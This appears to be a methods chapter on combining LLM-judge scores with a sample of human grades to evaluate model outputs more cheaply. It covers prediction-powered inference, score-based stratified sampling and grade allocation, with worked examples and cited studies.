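Longer texts cost more to grade. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 36 trained graders score texts for 200 writing and editing instructions, with nine model-written texts for each. If graders were paid $10 per set of nine, one grader per set would cost $2,000 and three would cost $6,000. Graders paid a flat rate would also earn very uneven hourly wages, because the English reference texts averaged about 1,600 tokens when the task was to write a whole piece but only about 400 when it was to fill in a missing passage.

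An LLM judge is much cheaper per response than a human grader. Doostmohammadi and colleagues put the cost of a full GPT-4 grading run at about $100 and the time at 15 to 20 minutes. For the 3,600 responses in their study, that is less than three cents each. A person who needed only 20 seconds per response would take 20 hours, and would have to work for $5 an hour to match the price. These figures are hard to reconcile with their description of GPT-4 grading as "not significantly cheaper than human evaluations". However, the judge's cost recurs, because every change to its prompt requires another run.

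### Correcting a judge with human grades

Since a judge is cheap and people are reliable, a study can have the judge score every response and people grade a random sample. Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining the two. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, who built a free software library for it called GLIDE, give the basic formula:

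corrected score = average automatic score over all responses + average (human grade − automatic score) over the graded sample

Suppose a model has responded to 1,000 prompts, and the judge's average half-credit score is 0.765. People grade a random sample of 100 of the responses.

| Human grade | Judge: correct | Judge: partially correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
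| Partially correct | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | 8 | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 17 | 17 | 100 |

On this sample the human average is 0.60 and the judge's is 0.745, a difference of −0.145. Adding this difference to the judge's full-set average of 0.765 gives a corrected score of 0.62. This is a little higher than the human average because the judge scored the sample slightly lower than the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many weak responses.

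A judge that scores too high does not bias the corrected score, because its error enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. If the judge scores responses 0.145 too high on average, the first term is 0.145 too high, and the second term is −0.145 on average across random samples. If the judge scores too low, the first term is too low and the second is positive. The correction is therefore unbiased for any judge, provided that the graded sample is random and nobody has tuned the judge on those same responses. However, it only brings the judge's scores into line with the graders', so if the graders overlook a kind of fault, the corrected score will not account for it either.

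The standard error falls from 4.4 points with the 100 human grades alone to 3.7. Matching that precision with only human grades would take about 138 of them.

A second version of the formula gives the judge a weight:

corrected score = human average on the sample + weight × (judge's average over all responses − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight is the covariance of the manual and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores, or 0.70 here. With this weight, the score becomes 0.614, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the 100 manual grades give as much precision as about 152 would without the judge.

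Merad and colleagues tested the method on 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had already labelled safe or risky. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled about 65.5% of them risky, but the true share was 52.5%. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the share of risky conversations from the remaining 100 and the judge's verdicts. Depending on the version of the method, the estimate was as precise as one from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. Using only the judge's verdicts gave a narrower interval, but it was centred on the wrong share.

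### How much a judge can save

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to a common practice in which researchers collect human ratings to show that a judge agrees with people, then discard them and report only the judge's scores. Kim treats the human ratings as the result and the judge as an aid, and works out how many human ratings a study needs. For a simple random sample, the formula rearranges to

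n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Here n* is the number of human grades needed for the desired precision without a judge, N is the number of responses the judge scores, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. The table gives the number of human grades needed with a judge to match the precision of 300 human grades without one.

| Correlation between judge and people | 300 prompts | 600 prompts | 1,200 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
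|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 286 | 279 | 275 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 234 | 211 | 199 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 159 | 129 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 96 | 71 | 62 |

The first column shows that a judge saves no grading unless there are more prompts than the panel would have graded without it. A team with 300 prompts that wants the precision of 300 grades has to grade all of them. Extra prompts help less and less, and the share of grades saved can never exceed R², so a judge with a correlation of 0.3 can save at most 9%.

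This is a problem for less-resourced languages, where graders are scarcest. Judges may predict human grades poorly in these languages, and large pools of good prompts are hard to find. The correction still prevents a poor judge from biasing the result, but the panel has to do nearly all the grading it would have done without the judge.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the savings. If 30 pilot responses show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79, so the largest possible saving could be from 9% to 62%. If the pilot overestimates the correlation, a team that plans around it will collect too few grades.

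Improving the judge can be a better use of money than giving it more responses to score. Feng and colleagues compared their judge's preferences with people's on pairs of complete texts. The judge agreed with people 92% of the time when its prompt included a reference answer and 56% of the time when it didn't. Reference answers take time to write, but they also help human graders.

No judge reduces the error from graders' leniency. With the same standard deviations as before and one grader marking 300 responses, the standard error is 5.7 points. Adding a judge that has a correlation of 0.6 and scores 3,000 responses lowers it only to 5.5. Without a judge, splitting the same 300 responses at random between two graders lowers it to 4.5. A team with one grader should therefore look for a second grader before using a judge to reduce manual grading.

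### Sorting responses by automatic score

Researchers can get most of the same benefit without a correction formula by sorting the responses into bins by the automatic judge's score, having people grade a random sample from each bin, and weighting each bin's average human grade by its share of all responses. This is stratified sampling with the judge's scores in place of task categories. Responses with similar automatic scores tend to get similar human grades, so the weighting corrects for a sample that happens to include too many weak or strong responses. Researchers use the judge's scores only to form the bins, so a judge that scores too high doesn't bias the result.

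In the example above, suppose the judge marked 68% of the 1,000 responses correct, 17% partially correct and 15% wrong. The human half-credit averages for those three bins are 0.788, 0.353 and 0.118. The weighted score is

0.68 × 0.788 + 0.17 × 0.353 + 0.15 × 0.118 = 0.613

This is almost the same as the 0.614 from the weighted correction and about as precise, since the 100 grades are equivalent to about 153.

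Liu and colleagues found the same overlap in a much larger comparison in October 2026. They simulated partial grading on three sets of human preferences between responses and on the 19 question-answering systems. In the main tests, people graded a quarter of the items. Without score bins, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for at least ten of the question-answering systems. Once they had sorted the items into ten bins, even the best possible linear correction cut the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Researchers have to estimate that correction from their sample, and when Liu and colleagues did so, it sometimes slightly increased the error.

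Using more bins can increase the error. With a budget of 100 grades, ten bins in each of four task groups left 30 of the 40 bins with only two grades each, and the error was larger than with five bins per group.

In the 2022 translation study, Saldías and colleagues had already found that using automatic scores for both the bins and the correction added almost nothing. Combining two different kinds of information worked better. When they drew sentences from every document in proportion to its length and then corrected the result with automatic scores, the average error fell by 14% for English to German and 23% for Chinese to English. On newer data it fell by 7% and 21%. They summarize this as a reduction of up to 20%. A 20% reduction has the same effect as collecting about 56% more grades, while a 7% reduction is equivalent to only about 16% more. The error varied so much from one draw to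 the next that they couldn't promise a given accuracy with fewer grades, so they recommend using the method to improve the estimate from a fixed budget.

### Sending more grades to the doubtful responses

If the judge is reliable on only some responses, it seems sensible to have people grade more of the others. Kim calculates the possible saving for two groups of responses. When R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the study needs up to 12.9% fewer human reviews than with equal sampling rates. When the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

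Dividing reviews badly between groups can add far more reviews than dividing them well saves. In one of Kim's examples, two groups of 500 responses have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 human reviews. The best split needs 94 reviews, and reviewing both groups at the same rate needs about 101. A split that sends most of the reviews to the group where the judge is good needs 195.

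Researchers rarely know beforehand where the judge is weak, and its confidence can mislead them. This explains the mixed results of unequal allocation in Liu and colleagues' comparison. For the system where unequal allocation halved the squared error, people gave the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest bins, so moving grades out of those bins lost nothing. For the system where it did the most harm, the judge rated the answers in the top bin as almost certainly right, and the rule cut that bin from 25 grades to five. People accepted only 77% of those answers, so the bin needed far more grades than it got.

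Liu and colleagues also spent about a fifth of the budget on a pilot to find where people's grades varied. For all 19 question-answering systems, an allocation based on the pilot did worse than one based on the automatic scores alone. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the automatic scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

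A more accurate score for each system doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. With 250 grades per system, unequal allocation lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it picked the wrong winner in 2.8% of simulations, compared with 0.9% for proportional allocation. With 100 grades per system, the error rates were 14.2% and 10.1%. Picking the winner depends on the gaps between the best system and its closest rivals, and unequal allocation made the estimates of those gaps less precise. Proportional allocation is therefore the better choice for a team that wants to pick one model.

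### Using three grades

The formulas use numbers, so researchers first convert the human and judge grades to strict, half-credit or lenient values. With a weight of 1, the correction in the example gives a strict score of 0.52, a half-credit score of 0.62 and a lenient score of 0.72.

This consistency can disappear if researchers choose the best weight separately for each score, because the three weights will usually differ. Score bins avoid the problem because each bin has the same weight in every calculation. In the example, the bins give 51% correct, 20% partially correct and 29% wrong, and all three scores are calculated from these shares.

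A judge that gives only three grades produces only three bins. For finer bins, researchers can ask it for the probability of each grade and add the probability of "correct" to half the probability of "partially correct". Liu and colleagues did the equivalent with wins, ties and losses. A judge that gives "partially correct" a probability of 1 and a judge that splits its probability evenly between "correct" and "wrong" both produce 0.5, but the human grade is much harder to predict in the second case. This doesn't bias the score, but it is another reason not to use the judge's average alone to decide where to send extra grades.

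### A procedure for a small team

1. Time the graders in the pilot and work out how many grades the budget allows after preparation, training and checking.
2. If the panel can grade the responses to every available prompt, do that and leave the judge out.
3. Otherwise, fix the judge's prompt and have it score every response from every system. Calculate its correlation with the pilot grades in the language of the study. Below about 0.4 it can save no more than 16% of the grades, which is hardly worth the trouble.
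4. Draw one random set of prompts, in proportion to the size of each task category, and have people grade every system's responses to those prompts.
5. For each system, sort all its responses into three to five bins by the judge's score, and merge any bin that has fewer than about ten human grades. Average the human grades in each bin and weight them by the bin's share of that system's responses.
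6. Report the plain human average next to the weighted score, along with the judge's correlation with the graders and the hours spent.

Liu and colleagues form the bins before they draw the sample. Weighting the bins after sampling instead loses a little precision, but it lets graders use the same prompts for every system, which makes comparisons between systems more precise. Each system needs its own bins and weights because a judge can score one system more generously than another.

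Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human grades per group for the usual margins of error. With fewer, researchers can use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the graded prompts, repeats the whole calculation on each and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The plain average is also a check on the weighted one. In the example, the two averages are 0.60 and 0.613. A gap of more than about 5 points would be unusual there, and would suggest that the sample wasn't random or that someone had matched the judge's scores to the wrong responses.
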